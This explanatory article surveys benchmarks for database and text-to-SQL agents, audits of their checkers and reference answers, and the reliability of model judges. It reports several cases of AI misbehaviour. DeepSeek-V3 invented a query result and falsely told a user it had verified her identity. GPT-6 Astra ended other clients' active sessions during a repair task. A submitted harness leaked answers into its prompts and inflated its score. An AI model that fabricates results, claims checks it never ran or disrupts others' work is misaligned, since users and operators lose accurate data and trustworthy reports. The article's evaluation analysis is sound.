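EHR-ChatQA's agents only read data, whereas DySQL-Bench, the benchmark from *Rethinking Text-to-SQL*, tests whether agents can change it reliably. Its 1,072 tasks cover 13 SQLite databases, and about half of the operations in the reference solutions are UPDATEs. In a typical task, a user wants to exchange a baseball bat, and the agent has to update the sales record and the associated costs. Conversations can last up to 30 turns.

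The harness checks the state of the database, ignoring columns that record when a row was created or changed. This check can't show whether the agent told the user the right thing, and an agent that did nothing would pass a task that required no changes.

GPT-4o solved 58.3% of the tasks in one run and 23.8% in all five runs. The table adds three other models, using unweighted averages of the published per-database results.

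| Model | One run | All five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.6% | 41.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 65.3% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 58.3% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40.7% | 11.7% |

The two Qwen models score almost the same in one run, but the 72-billion-parameter model is 10 points ahead when all five runs count. This may be partly because the same model also plays the user, which could make the user's phrasing easier for the agent to follow. The agents ran at temperature 0.6, so, unlike in EHR-ChatQA, their word choice also added to the variation.

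An unreliable agent can do more damage here, because a failed run may leave wrong data behind. In one conversation, a bowler named Stephanie asked DeepSeek-V3 to fix a tournament score. The model wrote a correct query to look up her ID, but instead of waiting for the database, it made up a result. It gave her ID as 14, when it was really 8, and told her it had verified her identity.

*Rethinking Text-to-SQL* reports that DeepSeek-V3 invented query results in 44.3% of its conversations, compared with 26.2% for OmniSQL-32B, a model trained specifically for SQL, and 0.09% for GPT-4o. The paper suggests that these models learned in training to solve problems step by step and supply each intermediate result themselves. The harness could prevent many of these errors by cutting off the model's reply at the end of the SQL block, so its handling of replies may explain part of DeepSeek-V3's low score.

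## The Data Agent Benchmark and DiagDBench: long runs with 2026 models

In the current version of the Data Agent Benchmark, only one run in 1,560 ended because a reply contained no tool call. The agents mostly fail because they plan the wrong calculation or write faulty code for the right one. DiagDBench, published in November 2026, gives agents a faulty database to repair. The best agent, which runs on GPT-6 Astra, averages 56 points out of 100. DiagDBench's published results don't separate format errors from runs that hit the round limit.

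### Questions spread over several databases

Ma, Shankar and colleagues based the Data Agent Benchmark on interviews with companies in six industries (*Can AI Agents Answer Your Data Questions?*, 2026). Each question requires data from at least two databases, which run on PostgreSQL, SQLite, DuckDB or MongoDB. The first version has 54 questions over 12 datasets, and the current one has 104 questions over 17. Published scores come from both versions, and *Learned Enterprise Data Comprehension* (September 2026) still uses the first.

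Company data is confidential, so the team took public datasets and made them messier. In the book dataset, for example, a book has the identifier `bid_123` in one database and `bref_123` in the other. The team also removed the publication date from its own column and had GPT-4o write it into a free-text field called `details`. The team computed the correct answers from the original, clean data.

The agent has four tools, which list a database's tables, run a read-only query, run Python code and return the final answer. No single query can reach both databases, so the agent usually fetches data from each and combines it in Python. In the first version's main tests, the prompt describes every database and gives hints about problems in the data, such as identifiers that differ in format.

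### How the agent submits an answer

The first version's prompt requires the agent to reply only with tool calls, without explanations. Python code must print its result as JSON after a fixed marker, but the final answer is plain text.

Each question has its own validation script, which checks whether the stored answer appears somewhere in the agent's text. If the answer is a list, every item must appear. In the invented test on parcels, "The total is 1600 grams" would pass, although AgentBench's checker would reject even "1600 grams". But "either 1600 or 2150" would pass too. Ma and colleagues accept this weakness because catching wrong extra values would take a human or language-model judge. The rule rejects fewer correct answers than an exact match would, but accepts more wrong ones.

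To appear on the leaderboard of EPIC Data Lab's *Data Agent Benchmark* site, a team must run every question at least five times and submit the answers in a JSON file. The score is the average success rate within each dataset, averaged across the datasets. In the first version, one dataset has 2 questions and another has 13, so each question in the smaller dataset counts 6.5 times as much as one in the larger.

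The first version limits a run to 100 iterations and one hour, and a tool call to 600 seconds. An iteration is one model reply, which can contain several tool calls. The current version keeps the 600-second limit but gives no cap on iterations.

### Run length and repeated attempts

Ma and colleagues ran each question in the first version 50 times with each of five models.

| Model | Average success | Solved at least once in 50 runs | Average iterations | Runs ended by a reply with no tool call | Total cost |
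|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 38% | 69% | 11.7 | 2.4% | $1,355 |
| GPT-5-mini | 30% | 59% | 7.2 | 0% | $67 |
| GPT-5.2 | 25% | 51% | 6.1 | 0% | $283 |
| Kimi-K2 | 23% | 56% | 22.8 | 0% | $1,304 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 9% | 40% | 8.5 | 63.4% | $140 |

The cap of 100 iterations affected few runs. Kimi-K2 averaged 56 iterations even on the question where it used the most. Runs that hit a limit count as runtime errors, which were negligible for four of the models. Kimi-K2 had runtime errors in 6.6% of its runs, mostly because the model provider's service failed. A cap of 20, as in DiagDBench, would have cut off many of Kimi-K2's runs.

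Ma and colleagues conclude that more iterations don't help on hard questions, since some runs with more than 50 tool calls still had almost no chance of success. This evidence is weak, as it was for InterCode's late rounds, because hard questions also cause long runs.

The third column is the benchmark's pass@50. For a smaller number of attempts k, the team estimates the chance of at least one success from n runs, c of them correct:

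pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. A question that a model solves in 5 of 50 runs has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@5 of about 42%. The gap between 38% and 69% for Gemini-3-Pro therefore shows that the model can solve many questions it usually gets wrong.

In the current version, three combinations of model and harness scored 57%, 52% and 48%. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table because both the questions and the agents changed.

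### Replies without a tool call

The first version's harness has two rules for a reply without a tool call. The run ends as a failure if the field for calls has no value, but the agent only skips a turn if the field holds an empty list. The first rule is as strict as AgentBench's rule on unmatched replies, and it ended almost two thirds of Gemini-2.5-Flash's runs.

Most of these failures came right after a large query result. The harness shows the model only the first 10,000 characters and saves the rest in a file, which the agent can open with Python. Gemini-2.5-Flash often returned nothing instead of opening the file. The harness's handling of long output probably helped cause the format error, and the rule on missing calls then made the error fatal.

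Only 36.6% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's runs avoided this ending, so its 9% success rate implies that about a quarter of those runs passed, which is close to GPT-5.2's rate over all its runs. The estimate is rough because the 9% gives every dataset equal weight. It probably also overstates how often Gemini-2.5-Flash would pass if no runs ended this way, since the runs that avoided this ending may have involved smaller results and easier questions.

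The problem has nearly disappeared for stronger models. Three of the other four models never ended a run this way, and the single case in the current version's 1,560 runs came from a Gemini model. But these counts cover only replies with no call. When a call has invalid arguments or Python prints its result in the wrong form, the agent gets an error and can try again. The first version's failure categories don't count such errors if the agent recovers. In Zhu and colleagues' shared framework, unparseable replies and invalid calls still made up a noticeable share of the error labels.

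### Wrong plans and faulty code

The table shows how Ma and colleagues classify runs that ended normally with a wrong answer.

| Main cause | First version | Current version |
|---|---|---|
| Right plan and data, faulty implementation | 45% | 57% |
| Wrong plan | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong table or column | 15% | 11% |

The first version's traces for the book dataset include an example of each. To find publication years in the `details` text, GPT-5.2 wrote code that collected every four-digit number beginning with 19 or 20 and kept the smallest. For one book from 2004, this could yield 1932, part of the book's ISBN.

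GPT-5-mini made a planning error on the same question, which asks for the decade with the highest average rating. It averaged the ratings of each book and then averaged those results, but the stored answer uses the average of all ratings. If one book has a single rating of 5 and another has nine ratings of 3, this method gives 4, while the average of all ten ratings is 3.2.

On another question, GPT-5-mini tried to search several columns, including `details`, for the word "English", but its earlier query had not fetched `details`, so it searched only the wrong columns. None of these mistakes violates the format rules or necessarily triggers an error message.

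The categories are not sharply separated. Ma and colleagues derived them from 30 failed runs on the book dataset, and GPT-5 then labeled 1,147 wrong answers for the first version. Some "wrong plans" may also be reasonable readings of the question. Suraj-gameramp (2026), in *[Leaderboard] SCRIBE (Actioneer)* submitted results for the first version, and in their review the maintainers pointed out a question that asks for an average rating without specifying which average. Averaging over reviews gives 3.547 and averaging over businesses gives 3.497, but only one of these passes.

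A plan can also fail because the agent doesn't revise it. According to *Evals for Data Agents*, which summarizes a talk by Shankar, agents often kept to their first plan even after the data contradicted it. Extra rounds would not help such an agent much.

Choosing the wrong data is probably rare because the prompt describes every database. In *DSABENCH* (Luo, Wu and Xu, 2026), agents instead have to search catalogs of 11 to 166 databases, and the best agent found exactly the right set in 60.6% of the tasks. The best score fell to 34.7% when agents also had to state correctly how the databases depend on one another. That stricter score also requires the right label for the type of task, and the published totals don't separate wrong labels from wrong dependencies.

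### One model in different harnesses

Ma and colleagues also compared two harnesses for Claude Opus 4.6 on the first version, with five runs per question. PromptQL, a commercial data agent, scored 51%, and the benchmark's standard harness scored 44%. PromptQL examines the databases in advance and builds a description of their tables, columns and relationships. Hasura, which develops PromptQL, co-authored the benchmark and ran the comparison.

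Each harness did much better than the other on some datasets. The standard harness scored 40% on both the Yelp dataset and a dataset about software packages, while PromptQL scored 80% on the first and 0% on the second. If we treat the 12 datasets as a random sample, PromptQL's average lead of 7 points has a standard error of about 7 points. The comparison is therefore good evidence that the harness affects which questions a model solves, but weak evidence that PromptQL is better overall.

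A custom harness can also inflate a score if its prompts contain leaked answers. Suraj-gameramp's harness has one agent plan the solution, another carry it out and a third review it. It first scored 83.87% with Claude Opus 4.7. The maintainers then found that some prompts contained answers or details derived from them, and the score fell to 71.99% after a rerun. On June 17, 2026, they found further leaks and withheld the corrected score as well.

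Outside databases, Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, has results for three models in two harnesses each.

| Model | Terminal-Bench's own harness | Harness from the model's developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% |

Each score has a margin of error of 2.6 to 2.9 points, and only the 8-point gap for Gemini 3 Pro is clearly larger than chance would explain. In these results, no harness is better in general, so a ranking of models in one harness may not hold in another.

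### DiagDBench: repairing a live database

*DIAGDBENCH* (Zhao, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can do some of a database administrator's work. Each task has a faulty PostgreSQL or MySQL database in a container, a user's complaint, and a workload (a set of SQL statements that runs slowly or fails because of the fault). The agent investigates by sending Bash scripts and reading their output. It has at most 20 interactions, which all count equally toward the limit, unlike in BIRD-Interact, where different actions use different amounts of a budget.

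Language models generated the faults from administrators' manuals and records of real incidents. The team then had an agent based on o3 attempt the repairs and kept the 600 tasks with the worst results. After an experienced administrator reviewed these, 454 test samples remained, 236 for PostgreSQL and 218 for MySQL. Scores are low partly because the team selected tasks that the o3 agent handled badly.

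At the end of the run, the agent must submit a diagnostic report and repair code. It may also submit a faster version of the workload. The harness then sets up the database again, injects the same fault and runs the submitted code. A repair that the agent made during the run but left out of its code gets no credit. This answer-format rule can lower an agent's score, though an administrator would also want a reusable script.

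### How DiagDBench scores a repair

The harness measures how long the workload takes before the fault and after the repair. It uses the median of five timed runs, and r is the second time divided by the first. If the agent rewrote the workload, GPT-6.1 Sol judges three times whether the new version has the same meaning, and the majority decides. The repair score R follows these rules:

- R = 0 if the workload fails, takes at least eight times as long as before the fault, or has a different meaning.
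- R = 80 − 10(r − 1) if r is at least 1 but below 8.
- R = 80 + 20(1 − r) if r is at least 0.2 but below 1.
- R = 100 if r is below 0.2.

For a workload that took 60 seconds before the fault, this gives:

| Time after the repair | r | Repair score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 seconds | 0.15 | 100 |
| 30 seconds | 0.5 | 90 |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 80 |
| 180 seconds | 3 | 60 |
| 420 seconds | 7 | 20 |
| 480 seconds | 8 | 0 |

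GPT-6.1 Sol also grades the report from 0 to 100 on four points. The report score is

D = 0.45 × root cause + 0.25 × reasoning + 0.20 × proposed repair + 0.10 × safety

and the total is 0.7R + 0.3D. Suppose a repair leaves the workload three times as slow as before the fault, and the report gets 60, 70, 50 and 90 on the four points. Then D is 63.5, and the total is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 63.5, or about 61. This incomplete repair would score above the best agent's average.

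Under the formula, code that changes nothing gets 60 repair points if the fault only tripled the running time, so a score of 56 doesn't mean that the agent repaired 56% of the databases.

### Scores for GPT-6 Astra and other models

| Harness and model | PostgreSQL | MySQL | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct, GPT-6 Astra | 56.81 | 55.61 | 56.24 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 53.62 | 51.22 | 52.44 |
| ReAct, Qwen3.8-Max | 43.64 | 46.31 | 44.92 |
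| ReAct, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 42.25 | 43.98 | 43.10 |
| ReAct, GLM-5.3-Flash | 41.43 | 44.58 | 42.97 |
| ReAct, Kimi K3 | 39.40 | 46.01 | 42.65 |
| DBAIOps, GPT-6 Astra | 23.27 | 11.03 | 20.55 |
| D-Bot, GPT-6 Astra | 20.09 | – | 20.09 |

Zhao and colleagues don't report the repair and report scores separately, so under the formula, GPT-6 Astra's average repair score with ReAct could be anywhere from 37 to 80. The judge comes from the same company as GPT-6 Astra, which might raise that model's scores relative to others. DBAIOps's overall score is also higher than 17.4, the average of its two parts weighted by number of samples, so the team may not have scored it on every MySQL task.

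When both ran GPT-6 Astra, the simple ReAct loop scored 3.8 points higher than Codex, OpenAI's own agent program. Zhao and colleagues give no margin of error. Assuming a standard deviation of 35 points for single-task scores, which is only a guess, the standard error of the difference is about 2.3 points if the tasks are not paired. ReAct's lead may be real, but chance could explain it.

GPT-6 Astra scored about 36 points lower in the other two harnesses, D-Bot and DBAIOps. Both write a diagnosis with recommendations, and a separate model call turns it into repair code, which the agent cannot test or correct. In the ReAct harness, GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-Max differ by only 11 points, so removing execution feedback from the repair matters more here than changing the model.

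### Missing submissions and the round cap

DiagDBench's error label for a missing submission covers any agent that doesn't submit everything required within the limit. An agent that writes a malformed report and one that is still investigating in round 20 would therefore get the same label. Zhao and colleagues show the label's share only in a chart.

The text gives an upper limit on missing submissions for GPT-6 Astra. Among the runs with an error label, 56.2% with ReAct and 52.8% with Codex had a working but still slow database. Missing submissions can therefore make up at most 43.8% with ReAct and 47.2% with Codex, and those shares also include workloads that failed and rewrites that changed the meaning.

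The harnesses may also differ in how they treat malformed submissions. DBAIOps gets a limited number of retries when its output format is invalid, and these don't count as diagnostic rounds. Zhao and colleagues describe no such retry for the ReAct agents. They also don't report how many runs used all 20 interactions or how scores change under a different cap, so it's unclear how often the cap limited a run.

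### A GPT-6 Astra run that stopped after ten rounds

In one published run, GPT-6 Astra failed with half of its rounds unused. The run used a PostgreSQL database of film data, and the user complained that everything was slow and that some transactions stalled. The workload had four large analytical queries and five transactions that write data and confirm the result.

In this fault, an uncommitted transaction still holds its lock. A statement that would change a table's structure has to wait for that lock, and later queries queue behind it, even though they only read data. Meanwhile, four other clients keep running bulk updates, eight more run analytical queries, and restrictive database settings slow everything further.

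GPT-6 Astra began sensibly by inspecting the locks, ending some of the queries and sessions, and refreshing the statistics that PostgreSQL uses to plan queries. The workload became slightly faster. The agent noticed that the bulk updates kept coming back, and it spent four rounds examining sessions and ending the processes behind them, but the clients reconnected and continued. After ten rounds it submitted its work with the repair incomplete.

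A human administrator criticized the run on three counts. Ending active sessions can interrupt someone's work, so the agent should have coordinated with the owners of those workloads. It should have traced the updates to the program sending them and reduced the load there. When the database stayed slow, it should have checked the settings and the use of shared resources.

The first criticism would be fair in a real company, but the agent in this test has nobody to contact. The agent could have addressed the third, but it stopped with ten rounds left, so a higher cap on rounds would not have helped this run. Zhao and colleagues report that agents often stop this way, once the obvious blocking is gone, without checking whether the database is still slow.

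## Correct results marked wrong: audits of database benchmarks

An agent can follow every stated rule and still fail because the checker requires a format that the task never mentions. AgentBench's prompt states that the answer must match exactly, but ELT-Bench, a test of data pipelines, often includes no such warning. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues, 2026) examined 660 table columns that ELT-Bench had marked wrong. It traced 33.0% of these mismatches to the benchmark, including 23.6% that were correct outputs rejected by a rigid checking script.

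### How the ELT-Bench audit worked

In each of ELT-Bench's 100 tasks, the agent collects data from sources such as files and other databases, loads it into the cloud database Snowflake, and writes SQL that turns it into new tables. The tasks call for 203 new tables, and the main score is the share whose columns match the stored versions. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the agent program SWE-Agent produced 46 matching tables, or 22.66%.

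In 81 tasks, the agent produced its tables, but at least one column didn't match the stored values. For each of the 660 mismatched columns, a second agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, looked for SQL that would reproduce the stored values exactly. It succeeded for 630 columns. For the other 30, it found no sensible reading of the task that would produce the stored values.

A data engineer then read every report and decided whether the agent or the benchmark was at fault. This step requires judgment, because SQL that reproduces a stored value explains the difference but doesn't show which version is right. Three other annotators repeated the step for 50 columns and agreed with one another 94.7% of the time.

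| Cause of the mismatch | Columns | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Agent: faulty SQL logic | 221 | 33.5% |
| Agent: wrong type of join between tables | 157 | 23.8% |
| Agent: other errors | 64 | 9.7% |
| Benchmark: correct output rejected | 156 | 23.6% |
| Benchmark: ambiguous description | 32 | 4.8% |
| Benchmark: wrong stored values | 30 | 4.5% |

The 156 rejected outputs are false failures. Some were rejected for their number format or row order. In others, the agent wrote 0 for a missing value when the description didn't specify what to do. This can affect more than format, because a zero lowers an average and a missing value doesn't. The share caused by format alone is therefore probably somewhat below 23.6%.

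Some of the wrong stored values are odd. For example, one column should contain a 1 for every post by "the most influential user", but the stored version marks the posts of two users with a reputation of exactly 995, who rank 306th and 307th. An agent that chose the user with the highest reputation, 87,393, would match 98.63% of the rows but still fail the column.

### A growth rate of 0.0441

One column has the description "The GNP growth rate of the country." (GNP, gross national product, is a measure of national income.) The agent used the standard formula:

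growth rate = (GNP − previous GNP) / previous GNP

If a country's GNP rises from 10,000 to 10,441, its growth is 441 / 10,000 = 0.0441. The agent gave this value for Aruba, but the stored value was 4.41, the same growth as a percentage. For all 178 countries with data, the stored value was exactly 100 times the agent's. The script compared the values as written, found no match in any row, and marked the column wrong.

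Zanoli and colleagues argue that "rate" suggests a fraction, so the agent's version may be more faithful. This seems too generous to the agent, because people usually quote growth rates as percentages. But the description allows both, and adding "as a percentage" would have made it unambiguous.

### Why 82.7% and 14.8% describe the same tasks

Of the 81 failed tasks, 14 contained only agent errors, 12 (14.8%) contained only benchmark errors, and 55 contained both. In total, 67 tasks (82.7%) had at least one benchmark error.

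The two figures are far apart because a failed task has about eight mismatched columns on average. If each mismatch independently had a 33% chance of being a benchmark error, a task with eight mismatches would contain at least one benchmark error 96% of the time (1 − 0.67⁸) and only benchmark errors about 0.01% of the time (0.33⁸). The real figures are less extreme because the number of mismatches varies between tasks and errors of the same kind tend to occur together.

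The 14.8% is the relevant figure for the pass rate. The 55 tasks with both kinds of error would fail even with a perfect checker, because it would still find a wrong column. The 82.7% measures how widespread the benchmark's faults are, not the share of failures that the agent didn't deserve.

Even 14.8% doesn't translate directly into the published score, because that score counts tables. A task with both kinds of error can contain a table with only benchmark errors, which would pass after a correction. Rescoring the tables measures the effect directly.

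### Scores before and after correction

Zanoli and colleagues loosened the script so that it accepts equivalent ways of writing numbers, percentages, true and false, and missing values, and ignores row order where the task doesn't specify one. They also removed the 30 columns with wrong stored values, because they had no reliable way to correct them. Three engineers had first written their own queries for these columns, but pairs of engineers agreed on only 57.8% of the columns on average.

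| Version of the benchmark | Tables passed | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 46 of 203 | 22.66% |
| Looser script only | 61 of 203 | 30.05% |
| 30 columns removed only | 50 of 203 | 24.63% |
| Both changes | 66 of 203 | 32.51% |

The corrections raised the score by 20 tables, or about 10 points, and most of the gain came from the script. The paper reports the cost of only two full runs, one for each agent, so the team apparently rescored the same outputs. If so, chance differences between runs did not contribute to the gain.

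The second agent, a simple ReAct loop with the same model, rose from 41 tables to 66. SWE-Agent had led by five tables on the original benchmark, but the two agents tied on the corrected one. The strict script had therefore lowered the ReAct agent's score more than SWE-Agent's.

This audit could only raise scores, because it checked only the failures for errors. Some false failures may also remain. Zanoli and colleagues report that people accepted 7 of 15 sampled columns that both the old and new scripts had rejected. However, they also state that neither script agreed with people on any of the 15, which contradicts the first figure because it would mean people accepted all 15.

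### Wrong reference SQL in BIRD and Spider 2.0

ELT-Bench marked correct results wrong more often because of its checker than because of errors in its stored values. Wrong reference SQL is the bigger problem in BIRD and Spider 2.0.

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026), Jin, Choi and colleagues in Daniel Kang's group at the University of Illinois audited Spider 2.0-Snow and BIRD Mini-Dev, a selection from BIRD's development set. An agent based on o3 tested each reference query against the database. Human experts checked every item the agent flagged, then looked for similar mistakes in other items. For BIRD, they also included errors from an earlier audit. They found errors in 263 of 498 items (52.8%) in BIRD Mini-Dev and 76 of 121 (62.8%) in Spider 2.0-Snow.

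The group sorted the errors into four types. An item can have several, so the columns add up to more than the totals.

| Type of error | Example | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The query doesn't match the question | It swaps latitude and longitude | 77 | 37 |
| The query misreads the data or the tables | It uses one budget row for an event that can have several | 152 | 44 |
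| The domain knowledge is wrong | It treats "K-12", which includes kindergarten, as grades 1 to 12 | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous | It asks for a doctor's diagnosis, which two tables record | 78 | 18 |

The first three types concern the substance of the reference answer, so changing the output format cannot fix them. They are also the larger problem, since 185 of BIRD's 263 flawed items and 58 of Spider's 76 have no ambiguity.

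The fourth type includes questions with several meanings and questions with an unclear output format. In seven of Spider's 18 ambiguous items, the evaluator marks the answer wrong unless the agent's SQL removes quotation marks from the values, a rule that appears in none of the seven questions. Kang uses one of these items, sf_bq017, as an example of this type in *Text-to-SQL Benchmarks Are Broken*. An agent that finds all the right values for this item but leaves the quotation marks in place gets the same mark as one that queries the wrong table. The seven items are about 6% of the 121, so unstated format rules account for only a small part of the 62.8%.

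The error rates also depend on what counts as an error. In *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, Liu, Wu and Fang (2026) used language models to flag items among BIRD's 106 financial questions, then checked these by hand. They judged 27 reference queries (25%) to be wrong, and an independent annotator confirmed 23 of them. In one, the question is about 2 September 1998, but the query selects 20 August 1997. They counted another 16 questions as ambiguous.

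Neither rate measures the share of correct answers that the benchmarks reject, because a flawed reference query can still return the right result on the test data, and an agent can make the same mistake as the annotator and pass.

### How corrections changed the BIRD ranking

To measure the effect on scores, Jin and colleagues took 100 random questions from BIRD's development set, corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 agents on both versions. On average, 16.4 answers per agent changed from wrong to right and 8.0 from right to wrong, so the average score rose by about 8 percentage points.

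The changes differed greatly between agents. CHESS rose from 62% to 81% and from seventh place to a tie for first. Contextual-SQL fell from first place to seventh, and OpenSearch-SQL from second to eleventh. SFT CodeS-15B fell from 56% to 52%.

Part of CHESS's gain came from correct answers that had been marked wrong. For 12 questions, the team changed only the reference query, and CHESS's result changed from wrong to right. In 11 of the 12, CHESS's original SQL already matched the corrected reference. In 5 of the 12, the annotator had left out the keyword `DISTINCT`, which makes SQL count each value only once. In the invented `parcels` table, `COUNT(city)` returns 4, the number of parcels, while `COUNT(DISTINCT city)` returns 2, the number of cities.

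Another 14 of CHESS's gains came on questions where the team had also rewritten the question or its background information. These gains are weaker evidence of false failures because the agent received a clearer task the second time. The 19-point jump therefore reflects both fairer marking and better questions.

The rank correlation between the original and corrected versions was only 0.32, where 1 means an identical order. The order clearly changed, but it is hard to say how much, because with 16 agents the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.7. Small gaps between agents on 100 questions could also be due to chance, so the corrected ranking does not reliably show which agent is best.

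Errors in a dataset can also spread to the models trained on it. Kang reports that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 164 original BIRD items learned to leave out `DISTINCT` and scored about 5% lower than one trained on corrected items. The test had only 91 questions, so the difference is about five answers at most.

### Wrong results marked correct

Some answers whose marks changed from right to wrong had been false passes, meaning wrong results that the original benchmark accepted. On two questions, for example, SFT CodeS-15B left out `DISTINCT`, as the annotator had.

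Wrong SQL can also return the same result as a correct reference by coincidence. In `parcels`, the condition `status != 'waiting'` gives the same total for Oslo as `status = 'sent'`, 1600 grams, because the table has no other status. Adding a lost parcel of 300 grams for Oslo would raise the first total to 1900 grams and leave the second at 1600. Jin and colleagues found six questions in their sample of 100 where the data masked a mistake in this way, and they added rows to expose the mistakes.

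In *SpotIt*, Klopfenstein, He and colleagues (2025) used a program that searches for a small database on which an agent's query and the reference query give different results. When they replaced BIRD's usual check with this search, the accuracy of ten text-to-SQL methods fell by 11.3% to 14.2%.

The reference query is often the one at fault, so not all of that fall consists of false passes. One question asks for the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The reference query uses the condition `rnp != '-' OR '+-'`, which is evidently meant to exclude both values. But the database treats the text `'+-'` on its own as false, so the condition excludes only the first. On BIRD's data, the reference and the agent's query return the same date of birth. SpotIt finds a database on which they differ, so the agent's query would fail the stricter check even though it is correct.

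### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set out two conditions for a sound test. Outcome validity requires that the checker accept a result if and only if the agent completed the task. Task validity requires that an agent be able to complete the task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. They built the Agentic Benchmark Checklist from these conditions, applied it to ten benchmarks, and found that seven violated outcome validity and seven violated task validity.

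Several checks concern answers and database states. An answer checker should accept equivalent expressions of the correct answer, and the task should specify the required answer format. A state check should accept every state that a successful agent could produce. It should also cover parts of the database that should stay the same, and be hard to pass with a trivial change.

The last requirement comes from τ-bench, in which an agent talks to a customer, follows company rules and changes a database. In 38% of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, such as a refund on a non-refundable ticket. The database should then stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. It would also pass any DySQL-Bench task that requires no changes. The do-nothing agent's 38% on the airline tasks is higher than the 35% that Zhu, Jin and colleagues give for an agent based on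 GPT-4o. On the retail tasks, it scores only 6%.

Benchmarks could reveal this problem by reporting the score of an agent that does nothing, or by scoring tasks that require a change separately from tasks that don't. Checking for an explicit refusal would fix more of it, but an agent that refuses everything would still pass.

In their checklist, Zhu, Jin and colleagues count a format error as a true failure if the task states the format. By this standard, GPT-4's missing `Action` label in AgentBench was a true failure, but the growth rate of 0.0441 was wrongly marked as one.

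### When auditors disagree

Ties show how much an audit's findings depend on the auditor's standards. A BIRD question asks for details of "the country with the smallest population". One query returns every country with the minimum population, and another sorts the countries by population and returns the first. If two countries tie for the smallest population, the results differ. Zhu, Jin and colleagues regard both queries as correct and attribute the difference to the question's ambiguity.

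Zanoli and colleagues, by contrast, count sorting the rows and taking the first as an agent mistake, because it returns an arbitrary row when there is a tie. They attribute a notable share of the faulty SQL logic in ELT-Bench to this pattern. Under the other team's standard, some of those 221 columns would count as benchmark errors, and the 33.0% would be higher.

Correcting a published score with a formula is risky for similar reasons. In a sample report for BIRD, Zhu, Jin and colleagues adjust a score p₀ for a share e of wrong reference queries:

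adjusted score = e + (1 − 2e) × p₀

With e = 11.65% and a score of 74.9%, the adjusted score is 0.1165 + 0.767 × 0.749, or about 69%. The formula assumes that the same share of passes and failures are wrong. Under another plausible assumption, that the benchmark misjudges correct and incorrect answers equally often, the true score would be higher than reported, at (p₀ − e)/(1 − 2e), or about 82%. In Jin and colleagues' corrected sample, 12 of the 16 agents scored higher, which fits the second assumption better, although clearer questions also helped.

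Using the newer error rate of 52.8% in the first formula does not work either. The formula assumes that every flawed item marks correct answers wrong and wrong answers correct, so at that rate it would give lower adjusted scores to agents with higher raw scores.

### Remedies and the errors they introduce

| Remedy | What it helps with | New error it can introduce |
|---|---|---|
| State the required form | Units, rounding, column order | A hint that gives away part of the task |
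| Normalize values | Number formats, true and false, row order | A real difference that passes as formatting |
| Accept several answers | Ties and ambiguous questions | A lucky guess that passes |
| Use several test databases | Wrong SQL that matches by coincidence | Correct SQL that fails against a wrong reference |
| Use a model as judge | Unusual but valid answers | Invented requirements, or wrong answers that pass |

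Stating the required form of the answer is usually the best first step, because it takes little effort and keeps the checker simple. It works well for the growth rate and for Spider's quotation marks. But the instructions must not give the agent part of the solution. For example, "Count each customer only once" makes a question clearer, but it also reveals that the query needs `DISTINCT`.

Normalization is useful for existing benchmarks because a team can apply it to stored outputs. But a script that treats 0.0441 and 4.41 as equal everywhere would also pass an agent that was wrong by a factor of 100 in a column that does specify percentages. Zanoli and colleagues had people check 20 of the columns that their looser script newly accepted, and the majority judged all 20 equivalent to the stored values. This is reassuring, but an error rate of up to about 14% is still possible with so small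 a sample.

Accepting several answers works well when a question has only a few sensible interpretations. One ELT-Bench column asks for a football team's wins in "the 2010 season", which could mean 2009/10, 2010/11 or the calendar year. The agent used 2009/10 but the stored values use 2010/11, so only about 40% of the teams matched. A checker could accept all three interpretations, as long as the agent uses the same one for every team.

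Zanoli and colleagues left such columns unchanged because they think agents should handle ambiguity. That would make sense in BIRD-Interact, where the agent can ask a simulated user for clarification. ELT-Bench's workflow has no user to ask, so it is largely luck whether an agent chooses the interpretation used in the stored answer.

Testing on several databases catches more wrong queries that return the right result by coincidence, but someone must decide what data those databases may contain. *ParSEval* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two queries that count schools, one by name and one by ID. On a test database with three schools, one of which has no name, the first query skips the unnamed school and returns 2, while the second returns 3. If names are never missing in the real database, this difference doesn't matter, and the test marks a correct query wrong. ParSEval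 therefore lets the user set such assumptions before it generates the data.

A language model used as a judge can recognize equivalent answers that the scoring rules don't cover. It may also be the only option in live use, where user questions come without reference SQL, as *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (2026) points out. But its error rate can be high. Liu, Wu and Fang audited a judge based on gpt-4o-mini that decided whether SQL matched a question. In a sample taken mostly from queries the judge had flagged, it had rejected 148 of 192 correct queries, or 77.1%. The usual rate is lower, because the sample deliberately included disputed cases.

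Most of these rejections happened because the query results included codes such as "E" and "z". The judge treated only A to D as valid and rejected the SQL for including the others, although the question didn't require excluding them. When the team hid the query results, the judge wrongly rejected only 7% of the correct queries but accepted 60% of the wrong ones, up from 14%.

Stronger models agreed with people much more closely than gpt-4o-mini did. On a random sample of 200 questions, Cohen's κ between model and human judgments was 0.42 for gpt-4o-mini, 0.94 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.93 for Claude Opus 4.7. In *AgentNLQ* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 231 of 235 BIRD items. It accepted wrong answers on the other four, which raised the measured pass rate from 66.8% to 68.5%.
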